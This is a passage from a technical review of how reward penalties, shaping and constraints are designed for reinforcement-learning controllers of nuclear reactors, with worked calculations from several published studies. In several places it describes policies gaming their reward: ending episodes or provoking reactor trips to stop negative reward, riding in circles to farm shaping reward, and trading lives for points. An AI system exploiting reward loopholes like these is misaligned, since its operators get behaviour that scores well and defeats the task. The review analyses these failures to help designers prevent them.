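where f₂ is the distance of the multiplication factor from exactly 1, and f₁ and f₃ measure how unevenly the six segments of the core share the power. With perfectly even power, a core 100 pcm away from critical would score 1,000, and a core 10 pcm away would score 10,000. The steep curve here surrounds a target instead of a danger.

### Holos-Quad: power error and early endings

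Tunkle and colleagues score each step with

r = 2 − |power − target|

in percentage points of full power. Besides the training cut-offs at a 5-point error and at the ends of the drums' travel, they end every run that exceeds 110% power.

The constant 2 matters only because episodes can end early. If every episode ran its full 200 seconds, the constant would add 400 to every policy's total and leave their ranking unchanged. With early endings, a policy that fails after 50 seconds collects at most 100, while perfect tracking collects 400. Tunkle and colleagues say the constant gives the policy an incentive to reach the next step, and the error term then fine-tunes the tracking. They also cut episodes off so that the policy doesn't gather experience in situations where it is already doing very badly.

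Ending an episode penalises an agent only if it would have earned more reward by continuing. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) notes that when rewards are positive, a designer needs no further penalty for breaking a limit, because receiving zero reward is already the worst outcome. When rewards are negative, the agent may learn to break the limit because ending the episode stops them.

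The Holos-Quad reward is positive for errors under 2 points and negative for errors between 2 and 5. A policy stuck at an error of 3 points with 100 seconds left would lose 100 in reward by continuing, but only about 3 by making one bad move that ends the episode. Raising the constant in the reward from 2 to 5 would remove this incentive to end the episode early. The incentive probably did little harm here, since the trained policy usually kept its error well below one point, but it could slow the early part of training.

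Instead of ending the episode outright, some designers multiply the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a probability of termination that rises as the policy breaks a limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robotics paper, shows that this factor also shrinks every penalty in the reward. At δ = 0.5 a penalty for excessive motor power counts half, and at δ = 1 it vanishes, so the robot loses no reward however much power it wastes. The paper avoids this by making every term non-negative and rewarding desired behaviour instead of penalising undesired behaviour. A reactor designer who combined this factor with a penalty for wear on the rods would face the same problem.

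The Holos-Quad reward has no separate safety term. Its error term grows before the cut-off, but it measures only distance from the target. It penalises power five points below target as much as power five points above, although only the overshoot brings the reactor closer to overpower. The reward doesn't include temperature or reactivity.

The 110% limit never takes effect during training either. The target power in the training pattern never exceeds 100%, so the 5-point rule ends the episode at 105% or earlier. By the prompt jump formula, a sudden reactivity step of 23 pcm at full power causes a 5% rise, and that step is only about a twentieth of the way to prompt critical. The policy gets almost no experience beyond that point, so changing the penalty's shape further out would have made little difference to what it learned.

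For the version with eight separate drum commands, Tunkle and colleagues tried one more penalty. They subtracted the difference between the fastest outward and fastest inward drum speeds, multiplied by a constant k:

r = 2 − |power − target| − k × (highest drum speed − lowest drum speed)

They chose k = 1, so the term can reach at most 1. They found that a higher value encourages the policy to leave all the drums still, which keeps them symmetric but can't follow a load. A lower value lets the power error dominate again. The term discourages uneven movement, and indirectly the uneven power that their single-point model cannot represent. But it penalises differences in speed, not angle, so a misalignment that has already built up adds no penalty as long as the drums turn at the same speed.

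### The boiling water reactor: a fixed charge at double power

Chen and Ray combine three terms in their reward:

R = −10 × |n − n_ref| − 0.01 × |rod speed| + Rᶜ

Rᶜ = 0 if −1 < n < 1, otherwise W = −2,000

In the model, n is the excess power, so 0 is the reference level, 1 is double that level and −1 is zero power. The target n_ref varies between −5% and +5%. The policy acts every 0.01 seconds, and each episode runs for 1,500 steps, or 15 seconds.

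The tracking term grows steadily with the error, but the constraint term is zero until power doubles and then subtracts 2,000 at every step. Just below double power, the penalty is about 10 per step, so one step past the limit is penalised as much as two seconds just below it. All rewards are negative, but episodes continue after a violation, so the policy can't avoid further penalties by breaking the limit.

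Chen and Ray say this term is meant to avoid unnecessary exploration, and they tuned W by hand based on how well training converged. A real plant would trip long before its power doubled, so the term isn't a safety limit in the usual sense. The reward has no term for reactivity, although a sudden step of 280 pcm would double power in this model and the policy can command a rod position worth up to 800 pcm before feedback, well above beta.

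The penalty on rod movement is meant to reduce mechanical wear, but it is very small. The allowed rod positions limit the rod speed to 0.04 in the model's units, and the penalty at that speed is 0.0004 per step. The penalty for a 1% power error is 0.1, or 250 times as much. Moving the rods faster therefore almost always increases the reward if it improves tracking, which is consistent with Chen and Ray's aim of settling quickly.

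How large would a fixed charge need to be? *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives an answer for the case in which a system that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step from then on. Suppose an action makes a violation unavoidable within H steps. At best, the policy collects the highest reward, r_max, for those H steps and then pays C forever. A safe action brings at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is sure to be better if

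C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

In Chen and Ray's reward, the maximum r_max is 0, the minimum r_min is about −10, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If a dangerous state becomes unavoidable one second (100 steps) before it occurs, a penalty C of 28 is enough. At five seconds, C has to exceed about 1,500, so 2,000 still suffices. At ten seconds, C has to exceed 230,000.

These figures are only a rough guide for this reactor because its power can double and then come back down, which stops the penalties. The penalties therefore deter less than the formula assumes. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also finds that the minimum penalty depends on the discount rate and the time to failure, and warns that negative rewards in safe states can raise it. That warning may apply to Chen and Ray's design, since all of its rewards are negative or zero.

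### The small pressurised water reactor: a hinge on cooling

A study from 2026 does include a term for a safety margin. Park, in *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, simulates a pressurised water reactor of 160 megawatts (thermal), similar to a design by the company NuScale. The policy controls the rods and the water supplied to the steam generator. Its reward is

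r = −0.6 × |power error| − 0.25 × (η_max − η) − 0.10 × ‖Δa‖² − 0.05 × max(0, 5% − DNBR margin)

where η is the plant's thermal efficiency and Δa is the change in the policy's commands since the previous step. The squared term discourages constant small reversals of the valves and rods, which Park calls chattering. Because of the square, a change ten times as large costs a hundred times as much, so small corrections are nearly free.

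The last term is zero while the DNBR margin is above 5% and rises linearly as the margin falls below that, so it starts to grow before DNBR reaches the limit. Park sets the limit at a DNBR of 1.3 but doesn't define the margin. If the margin is the percentage above 1.3, the term starts to grow when DNBR falls below 1.365. The lowest DNBR in Park's tests was 2.15, so under that definition the term was zero throughout them.

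Its weight is also low. If Park measures both terms in percent, running the fuel at its DNBR limit incurs a penalty of 0.25, the same as a power error of 0.42 percentage points. A policy could therefore increase its total reward by running at the limit if that slightly improved tracking. Park labels the term "soft safety" and relies on separate constraints and a filter to enforce the limit.

| Study | Before the limit | At the limit |
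|---|---|---|
| Tunkle and colleagues | no safety term; cost of power error grows linearly | episode ends |
| Chen and Ray | constraint penalty is zero; cost of power error grows linearly | 2,000 per step past double power |
| Park | hinge grows within 5% of the DNBR limit | hinge keeps growing; separate constraints apply |

None of the three uses a barrier penalty on a safety variable.

### Steep or flat?

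A growing penalty scores x = 0.95 worse than x = 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty scores them the same, so the policy can learn the difference only from what happens afterwards. Training does teach some of this difference, because the algorithm estimates how much reward tends to follow each state, and states that often come before a violation get lower estimates. But this takes many violations, and a policy that already behaves fairly well produces few.

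Random disturbances in the simulator can make the expected penalty grow as x approaches the limit, even if the penalty formula is flat until the limit is crossed. Suppose the limit is x = 1 and disturbances shift x by a typical 0.05 from one step to the next. The chance of crossing the limit on the next step is practically zero from x = 0.5, about 2% from x = 0.9 and 42% from x = 0.99, and the expected penalty rises in the same proportion. An explicit early penalty is therefore less necessary when training includes realistic noise than when the simulator has none.

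How much the slope matters also depends on the algorithm. Tunkle and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, which compares the results of sampled actions without differentiating the reward. Park's training method differentiates the reward through a neural network model of the plant to find how each command should change. Outside its 5% margin, the hinge has zero slope and contributes nothing to that calculation, whereas a barrier has a nonzero slope everywhere. The inverse barrier's slope is 4 at x = 0.5, 100 at x = 0.9 and 10,000 at x = 0.99.

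Slopes that large can also make learning unstable. At x = 0.99, a measurement error of ±0.005 can put the inverse barrier anywhere from 66 to 199, so the policy may receive very different scores for the same state. The reward used by Radaideh and colleagues has a similar problem near its target. It can double when the core moves from 10 pcm to 5 pcm away from critical, but the simulations used to calculate it are uncertain by about 9 pcm.

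Large penalties cause problems in training even when they are flat. Chen and Ray train the network that estimates future reward by minimising its squared error. An unexpected penalty of 2,000 adds 4 million to the total squared error, while an unexpected penalty of 0.1 for poor tracking adds 0.01. A few violations in a batch can then outweigh everything the network might learn about ordinary control. Chen and Ray tuned W for convergence, which suggests that they chose the size of the penalty more to keep training stable than to reflect an estimate of harm.

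Steep penalties can also make a policy too cautious. In a simple example, a reactor has a target of 100% power and a limit of 110%, the reward falls by 1 for each percentage point of tracking error, and x is power divided by the limit. At full power, x is already 0.91. With an inverse barrier of weight 1, the policy scores best by holding power at 99.5%, which is harmless. With a weight of 5, it scores best at 86.5%, so the plant would lose more than an eighth of its output to avoid a limit it wasn't going to reach. With a logarithmic barrier of weight 5, the policy still scores best at 100%.

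Where the penalty begins can matter as much as how fast it grows. Much of that caution disappears if x is measured from full power, as in the example at the beginning, and set to zero below it. The inverse barrier is then 0 at 100% power, 1 at 105% and 9 at 109%, so it does not discourage the policy from running at full power during normal operation.

The most defensible choice is probably a compromise in which the penalty is zero in the normal operating range, grows from a margin that reflects measurement uncertainty, and is capped to keep the numbers manageable. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the three reactor studies reports training the same policy with several penalty shapes. The fuel arrangement study took its weight of 25,000 from an earlier test of values between 1,000 and 100,000, but that test compared weights rather than penalty shapes, and it concerned a static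 design problem.

The fusion study's approach is useful when the limits themselves are uncertain. Its policy receives the limits as inputs and is trained on many different values, so an operator can tighten one later without retraining. In simulation the policy mostly stayed within the limits, but it had trouble with a strict limit on how fast the plasma's stored energy may change, and raising the penalty didn't solve this. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* suggests that the plasma sometimes physically cannot avoid such a fast change, and then no penalty of any shape or size would help.

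## Why can a heavily penalised policy still be unsafe?

In the fusion study, a larger penalty failed because the plasma sometimes had no safe path. A reactor usually has one, but a policy trained with a large penalty may still miss it. This is a little surprising, because *Safe Value Functions* proves that there is always a finite penalty at or above which the policy with the highest possible return avoids failure wherever that is possible.

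A heavy penalty can make a policy avoid failure only where the system allows it. Suppose the Holos-Quad is at 109% power with a reactivity of 240 pcm, half of beta. It hasn't reached the 110% cut-off, but power is multiplying by 2.7 every six seconds and the drums need about 13 seconds at full speed to cancel that much reactivity, so failure is already unavoidable. A good penalty therefore has to keep the policy out of such states, well before any reading crosses a limit.

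The proof also assumes that the system has no random disturbances and that there is a maximum time between when failure becomes unavoidable and when it occurs. It applies to the best possible policy, which training may never find. Penalties often work in practice. *Safe Value Functions* cites a robotics-style benchmark in which they outperformed methods designed for constraints. Failures occur when the penalty is too small for the task or when the theorem does not cover the conditions.

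### A low price for a serious limit

In Park's reward for the small pressurised water reactor, running the fuel at its DNBR limit is penalised no more than a power error of 0.42 percentage points. The penalty keeps growing past the limit, but slowly. The figures below, which Park doesn't report, extend that calculation under the same assumptions about Park's units and margin.

| DNBR | Penalty per step | Power error with the same cost |
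|---|---|---|
| 1.365 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.30 (the limit) | 0.25 | 0.4 points |
| 1.17 | 0.75 | 1.3 points |
| 1.00 (cooling fails) | 1.40 | 2.3 points |

This reward penalises losing effective cooling at the fuel surface about as much as missing the power target by 2.3 points. The efficiency term has a weight of 0.25, so a gain of one percentage point in thermal efficiency would also offset the penalty for running at the limit. To make that penalty equal to the one for a 10-point power error, Park would need to raise its weight 24-fold, to 1.2.

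Park adds two layers of protection to the reward, so the small weight doesn't make the whole design unsafe. A designer can also let the training program adjust the weights. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) does this for a salt-cooled reactor and uses fixed weights as the baseline.

### Rare events barely move an average

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average return. If a behaviour causes an event with probability p, and the event incurs a penalty C, the risk lowers the average return by p × C. The behaviour still raises the average return if it gains more than p × C in other rewards.

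Chen and Ray's penalty of 2,000 can fail to deter a rare power excursion, even though the penalty for a 1% power error is only 0.1 per step. Suppose a more aggressive way of moving the rods takes power past double for a single step in one episode out of 10,000. Ignoring discounting, the penalty averages 0.2 per episode. Moving the rods this way still gives a higher average reward if it improves tracking by one percentage point for three of the episode's 1,500 steps.

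Raising the penalty C helps in principle, but for rare events it would have to be very large. In the Holos-Quad reward, tracking the target 0.2 points more closely throughout a 200-second episode earns 40. To outweigh that gain, the penalty for a one-in-a-million event would have to exceed 40 million, while a perfect episode earns only 400. When a penalty that large did occur, it would swamp everything else the network learns.

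It would probably never appear. Tunkle and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, which is equivalent to 10,000 full episodes. The chance that 10,000 episodes contain no case of an event with probability p is about e^(−10,000p):

| Probability per episode | Chance that training never includes the event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

Many faults never occur in training. Tunkle and colleagues, for example, disabled drums and added noise to the power reading only when they tested the finished policies. A penalty for the consequences of a stuck drum cannot influence a policy if no drum sticks during its training. Designers can deliberately add faults to training, and make them happen much more often than they do in a plant, but they can only add faults they have thought of.

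Averages cause another problem when a designer is willing to accept a small risk. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example with two actions, one safe and one that earns a reward and then leads to failure. The best policy always chooses the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never chooses it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all policies score the same, however often they fail. The designer therefore can't set the chance of failure at, say, 1% by adjusting the penalty alone.

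### Failures that the network forgets

A policy that was penalised for a disaster in training can still repeat it later. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. A DQN learns from a stock of recent experiences. Once the policy avoids disasters, newer experiences replace the examples of them, and the remaining data no longer keeps the estimates for dangerous states low. The estimates drift, and the policy eventually repeats the mistake. A larger penalty doesn't help once the examples that included it have been removed from the stock.

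Their simplest test puts a player on a hill, with position running from 0 to 1. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more, but past 1 the player falls off and the episode ends. The correct policy is to climb, then step back when close to the edge. The DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, towards the edge.

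A reactor reward can have the same shape. If thermal efficiency rises with temperature and the reward includes efficiency, the score improves all the way to the temperature limit. Lipton and colleagues tested only DQNs, and none of the reactor policies discussed so far uses one. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind the Holos-Quad policy, discards its data after each round of updates, so it doesn't keep old failures either. It is an open question whether it forgets them as badly when used for reactors. Tunkle and colleagues found that their single-speed policy got worse after 1.2 million steps, but they attribute this to a lack of further improvement in reward and don't mention forgotten failures.

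### Harm that arrives too late to count

Discounting also weakens penalties that arrive late. Tunkle and colleagues kept their software library's default discount factor of 0.99. With one-second steps, a penalty five minutes away must then exceed about 20 to outweigh a reward of 1 now.

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before the harm. For harm an hour away it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, and after roughly two and a half hours it exceeds the largest number the usual 32-bit floating-point format can hold. Xenon typically takes longer than that to peak after reactor power is cut, so a designer can't fix this by choosing a bigger penalty.

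The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Chen and Ray also set the discount factor to 0.99, but their policy acts every 0.01 seconds, so its effective horizon is about one second. The steam-driven oscillation in their reactor has a period of about 2.4 seconds. A penalty at the next peak therefore counts for 9% of its full value, and one at the peak after that for less than 1%. A policy could gain a little accuracy now by strengthening an oscillation whose penalties fall mostly beyond its horizon.

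A discount factor closer to 1 would give late penalties more weight. For a penalty six hours away to keep half its value, the factor would have to be 0.99997 with one-second steps, or 0.998 with one-minute steps. But it is then harder to determine which of thousands of earlier actions caused a late penalty, which makes learning slower and noisier. One-minute steps reduce the number of actions but are too slow for controlling power. It may be better to use two controllers, a slow one that plans for xenon and a fast one that follows the resulting power target.

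Changing the discount factor alone would not have helped in the Holos-Quad case, because the training episodes last 200 seconds and end long before a xenon penalty could apply.

### Ending the episode as a way out

The Holos-Quad reward is negative for errors above 2 points, so a policy stuck far from its target has an incentive to end the episode early. A designer can remove that incentive by raising the constant in the reward or by penalising early termination.

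A policy stuck at an error of 4 loses 2 per step, which adds up to a discounted loss of 200 over a long run with a discount factor of 0.99. Just inside the 5-point cut-off, the loss is 3 per step, or 300 in total. A penalty of 300 for ending early would therefore be enough to offset the gain from doing so at any error the training rules allow. The penalty must not apply when an episode reaches its 200-second time limit, because the policy would then be penalised for succeeding.

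In a plant, the nearest equivalent to ending an episode is a reactor trip. If a simulator stops at every trip and the reward for continuing is negative, training favours policies that provoke trips when control becomes difficult. Each of those trips might be safe, but the controller would be using the protection system to avoid further negative reward.

### Penalties that favour doing nothing

Too large a penalty causes a different failure. In the Holos-Quad version with eight separate drum commands, penalising uneven drum speeds with a weight k above 1 favoured leaving every drum still.

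A heavy penalty on differences in drum speed can teach a policy to hold the drums still before it has learned to follow the load. An untrained policy moves the drums almost at random. If each of eight speeds is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5 degrees per second, the average gap between the highest and the lowest is 7/9, or 0.78. Even with power exactly on target, the average reward per step is then roughly 2 − 0.78k, where k is the penalty weight. This is 1.22 at k = 1 but −0.33 at k = 3, and holding the drums still removes the penalty at once. A reactor whose drums never move can't follow demand, correct for xenon or reduce power when something else goes wrong.

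The chosen value of k = 1 didn't work well either. Tunkle and colleagues needed several attempts before training made progress, and the resulting policy still moved the drums unevenly. Dividing its total error by its average error suggests that it ran for only about 1,550 seconds of the 20,000-second test. The only rule they describe for stopping a test is power above 110%, so the policy with the extra penalty probably exceeded that limit. The version without it lasted the full test, though many of its drums got stuck at one end of their travel.

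Changing the controller's structure did work. Tunkle and colleagues trained one policy and gave each drum its own copy, which receives only that drum's angle. Drums at the same angle then receive the same command, so they move together without any penalty on asymmetry. Building such a simple requirement into the controller is more reliable than searching for a penalty weight to enforce it.

### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

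Extra rewards can also teach a policy the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles. It received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so each lap increased its total reward.

Suppose a designer gives the policy 1 unit of reward for every percentage point by which the DNBR margin rises and subtracts nothing when it falls. A policy that swings power so that the margin drops and recovers by 5 points every minute then receives 5 units a minute, even though it makes the plant less steady.

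Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state that is higher where the state is better. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the extra rewards add up, after discounting, to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

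because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a long run the first part shrinks to nothing, and the second is the same for every policy that starts from the same state. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the DNBR example, with the margin as Φ, a fall costs almost exactly what the later rise earns. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, can make the best policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the system.

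Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, which is also its main limitation as a safety measure. If the best policy under the original reward runs the reactor at a cooling limit, it remains the best policy after shaping. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding a shaping reward has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A low potential near a limit therefore makes the learner cautious at first, but later experience can override that caution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theory to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. A safety penalty meant to change the best policy must lie outside that set.

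The cancellation may also be incomplete when episodes end early, because γᵀΦ(final state) may still be large. A policy could then gain by ending the episode in a state with high potential. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes this gain.

### A test on a pressuriser

*Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control* (Seoung and Lee, 2026) tests potential-based shaping on a nuclear task. The pressuriser is a tank of water and steam that keeps a pressurised water reactor's coolant at the right pressure. The policy moves two valves to bring the water level from about 70% or 30% to 50%. It acts every 12 seconds for up to four hours in the Compact Nuclear Simulator of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

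A second learning program, the meta-policy, sets the shape of the potential, a peaked curve defined by seven numbers. Every ten episodes it receives two scores, one for tracking error and one for undershoot (the level falling below target), and adjusts those numbers. Seoung and Lee varied the relative weight of the two scores from 1:0, which gives undershoot no weight, to 1:30. They ran eight experiments of about 10,000 episodes each and averaged the results over the last 200 episodes.

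| Tracking : undershoot | Down from 70%: squared error | Down: undershoot | Up from 30%: squared error | Up: undershoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 303.5 | 1.414 | 50.7 | 4.056 |
| 1:10 | 266.8 | 0.011 | 67.6 | 3.655 |
| 1:20 | 293.2 | 0.517 | 88.4 | 2.904 |
| 1:30 | 270.9 | 0.188 | 94.1 | 1.432 (overshoot) |

On the way up, going from 1:0 to 1:20 cuts undershoot by 28% but raises the squared error by 74%. The last figure measures overshoot, so it doesn't continue the trend, although Seoung and Lee present it as the lowest violation.

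On the way down, 1:10 gives the best result on both measures, and heavier weights do worse. Seoung and Lee conclude that the undershoot penalty helped the policy to track. That is possible, but they report only one run per setting, and reinforcement learning results often vary a lot between runs. The squared errors are also very high. A level that never moved from 70% would score 400, so 266.8 suggests that the level stayed far from 50% for much of the time. This may partly explain the near-zero undershoot, because a level that stays high can't undershoot.

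By the theorem, the choice of potential can't change which policy is best, so fully trained policies should behave alike whatever the meta-policy's weights. The differences in behaviour must therefore come from incomplete learning, chance or changes to the valve policy's own reward, whose weights Seoung and Lee don't list. If incomplete learning is the cause, the undershoot penalty may lose its influence as training continues.

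An episode ends if the level falls below 17% or rises above 99%, and the meta-policy is penalised when this happens. The printed reward for the valve policy includes no such penalty, and it is always negative away from the target. A policy stuck at 30% could therefore stop accumulating negative reward by letting the level fall below 17%. Shaping can discourage this during learning, but the underlying reward may still favour it.

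### A learned danger signal

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy for forgetting that they call intrinsic fear. Alongside the policy, they train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability that the current state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. When a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the states just before it in a danger list and the earlier ones in a safe list. The fear model always trains on equal numbers from both lists, so old disasters keep their influence however rare they become. The policy's learning target is then reduced by

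λ × (estimated probability of catastrophe)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty.

On the hill, with a radius of 5 steps and λ = 40, every policy trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying old catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did no better than the ordinary DQN. Results on three Atari games were mixed. In *Asteroids* the method scored higher and lost fewer lives, and in *Freeway* it learned to score where the ordinary DQN earned nothing. In *Seaquest* it scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the policy may have been trading lives for points, which would be another example of the weighting problem.

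A fear penalty of weight λ provably lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the loss could be 0.4, a large part of the maximum reward. The bound is therefore reassuring only when good operation rarely comes near danger states. A reactor that earns most of its income close to its thermal limits may not meet that condition.

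Choosing the radius is harder for a reactor than for a game. In a pole-balancing task, a radius of 5 steps sometimes failed because the warning came when the pole was already certain to fall, and a radius of 20 worked better. With one-second steps, a radius of 20 would give useful warning of slow overheating, but xenon would need a radius of around 20,000. If an episode is shorter than the radius, the method labels every state in it as dangerous, so the fear model has few safe states to compare with the dangerous ones.

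The method also needs catastrophes to learn from. These are harmless in a simulator, but a fear model trained there recognises only the disasters that the simulator can produce. A fear model trained on the Holos-Quad's point model would never learn that uneven drum positions can overheat one side of the core. Researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), but none of the reactor studies described so far has used it.

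### Scoring the worst runs

A designer can also replace the average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of runs. Suppose a riskier style of control gains 10 in every run through better tracking but allows a fault with a penalty of 2,000 in one run out of 1,000. The fault lowers the ordinary average by only 2, so the riskier style scores higher. Among the worst 1% of runs, one in ten includes the fault, so the average penalty there is 200. A policy trained on CVaR would give up the gain of 10 to avoid the fault.

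Averaging over only the worst 1% of runs multiplies the weight of a rare event by at most 100. If the fault occurs once in a million runs, its average penalty within the worst 1% is only 0.2, and the riskier policy again scores better. A designer could use the worst millionth instead, but would then need many millions of runs to estimate it. Even the worst 1% of 10,000 runs is only 100 runs, so the training signal is noisier than an average over all the runs.

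Other measures have their own gaps. Lipton and colleagues review several, including a 1994 proposal by Heger to judge each action by its lowest possible return. This avoids estimating probabilities, but if the simulator's disturbances have no upper bound, almost every action has the same terrible worst case and the measure can't distinguish between them. Penalising the variance of returns gives rare disasters more weight, but it doesn't penalise a policy with a constant power error of 4 points, because that policy's returns don't vary. Hans and colleagues suggested minimising the chance that the return falls below a threshold, with a backup policy to steer away from unsafe states, but they worked only with problems small enough to list every state in a table.

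Lipton and colleagues point out that none of these measures addresses forgetting. The measures also can't make up for a fault that is missing from the simulator. The Holos-Quad, boiling water and pressuriser policies all learned from average returns, so these reactor studies give no direct evidence of how much a tail measure would help.

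## Can safety limits be enforced instead of penalised?

A penalty of any shape is weighed against the rest of the reward. Engineers can also set the limit separately from the reward. Constrained training searches for the best policy whose violations stay below a stated amount. A safety filter checks each command during operation, before it reaches the plant. Park's study of a small pressurised water reactor combines the two and claims certified safety, but the published figures suggest that power changed much faster than one of the limits allowed.

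### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual observations, actions and rewards. The cost C might be 1 at every step that the plant spends past a limit and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that gives

the highest expected return J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C is the expected total cost of a run and d is the most the designer will accept. The usual method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is Lagrangian relaxation. It replaces the constrained problem with

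max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight, but the training program sets it. The program improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the cost is above d or lowers it if the cost is below d.

Suppose a designer accepts an average of one violating step per run, and each update adds 0.01 to λ for every violating step above that. A policy that averages 21 violating steps raises λ from 0 to 0.2. If the next policy averages 11, λ rises to 0.3, and it keeps rising until the average reaches one. The designer never has to decide how many points of power error a loss of cooling margin is worth, a figure that Park's reward sets so low. An engineer can judge a limit of one violating step per run much more easily.

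*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that the method cannot guarantee strict compliance and may oscillate near the limit. The multiplier reacts only after violations occur, so a policy can break the limit, become overcautious as λ rises, and break the limit again once λ has fallen. Many applications need stricter, state-wise constraints, which *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) describes as requiring the policy to avoid unsafe states at every step, during learning as well as in operation.

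### An early nuclear example

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Yixuan Sun and colleagues applied learned multipliers to a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. Their policy only chooses a power level, and three PID controllers adjust the reactivity and the two pumps to reach it. This arrangement allows the policy to be overridden. The reward is minus the squared difference between the chosen power and the demand. Demand falls by up to 50% in the test transients.

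The constraints are a minimum temperature where the secondary salt enters the heat exchanger and a maximum where it leaves. Both limits vary over time, and the policy receives them as inputs. The limits are meant to reduce thermal stress, which wears out components over many power cycles. Violating one would shorten the heat exchanger's life but wouldn't by itself endanger the fuel.

Sun and colleagues want a whole run to be free of violations with high probability:

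Pr(no violation in the run) ≥ 1 − Kδ

K is the number of limits, here two, and δ is the risk allowed for each. Training can't use this probability directly because its gradient is intractable. Each limit therefore has an indicator, equal to 1 at a step that violates the limit and 0 otherwise. The average value of an indicator is the chance of a violation at that step, so adding these chances over a run gives the expected number of violating steps. The chance of at least one violation in the run can't exceed this sum. So if the expected number of violating steps per run is at most δ for each limit, the original condition holds.

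For 95% of runs to be free of violations, δ has to be 0.025, which allows each limit to be broken for an average of only one step in every 40 runs. This target is more cautious than necessary, because a single excursion lasting 100 steps counts as 100 violations.

The multipliers start at zero and change more slowly than the policy, so the policy first learns to follow demand and then gives up some accuracy to stay within the limits. To prevent oscillation, Sun and colleagues let the multipliers rise but never fall, so a multiplier that climbs too high early in training stays too high.

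They couldn't train on SAM, Argonne's detailed plant simulator, because it is too slow. The slides *Reinforcement Learning for Performance Optimization* (2025) put the computing time for a 1,000-second transient at about 16 hours. Training took 21,600 runs on 36 parallel workers, and at that speed it would have lasted more than a year even if every run covered only 1,000 seconds. Sun and colleagues instead fitted a fast approximate model to SAM's output. On 30 test runs in the fast model, they compared the learned multipliers with fixed ones:

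| Multiplier | Share of time in violation | Reward minus violation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37% | −1,600 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |

Learning the multipliers halved the time in violation compared with the best fixed weight. That is a fairly small gain, and some of it may be chance, since the table has one figure per setting and a weight of 0.5 does slightly worse than 0.4. The practical benefit is that nobody has to search for a good weight. At 0.1, the policy spent more than a third of its time past a limit.

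The choice of network mattered more. Sun and colleagues trained a second policy in the same way but with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and it violated the limits 8% of the time. Adjusting the multipliers therefore doesn't ensure that the trained policy will respect the limits.

### What a bound on the average leaves open

Even the best policy's violation rate of 0.15% over 2,250 steps is about 3.4 violating steps per run, more than 100 times the 0.025 allowed by the condition for 95% clean runs. At that level, the bound gives no information about how many runs are clean. The 30 test runs contained roughly 100 violating steps. These could all have come from one very bad run or been spread evenly, at three or four per run. The average would be the same, but the difference could be large for a reactor.

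Any limit on average violations still allows rare runs with long violations. An average limit of one violating step per run permits one run in a thousand to spend 1,000 steps in violation if the other 999 have none. As with a fixed penalty, a fault missing from the simulator has no effect on training.

The way a study defines its cost can make this much worse. For the DNBR limit of 1.3, the cost in Park's training problem is

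c₁ = 1.3 − DNBR

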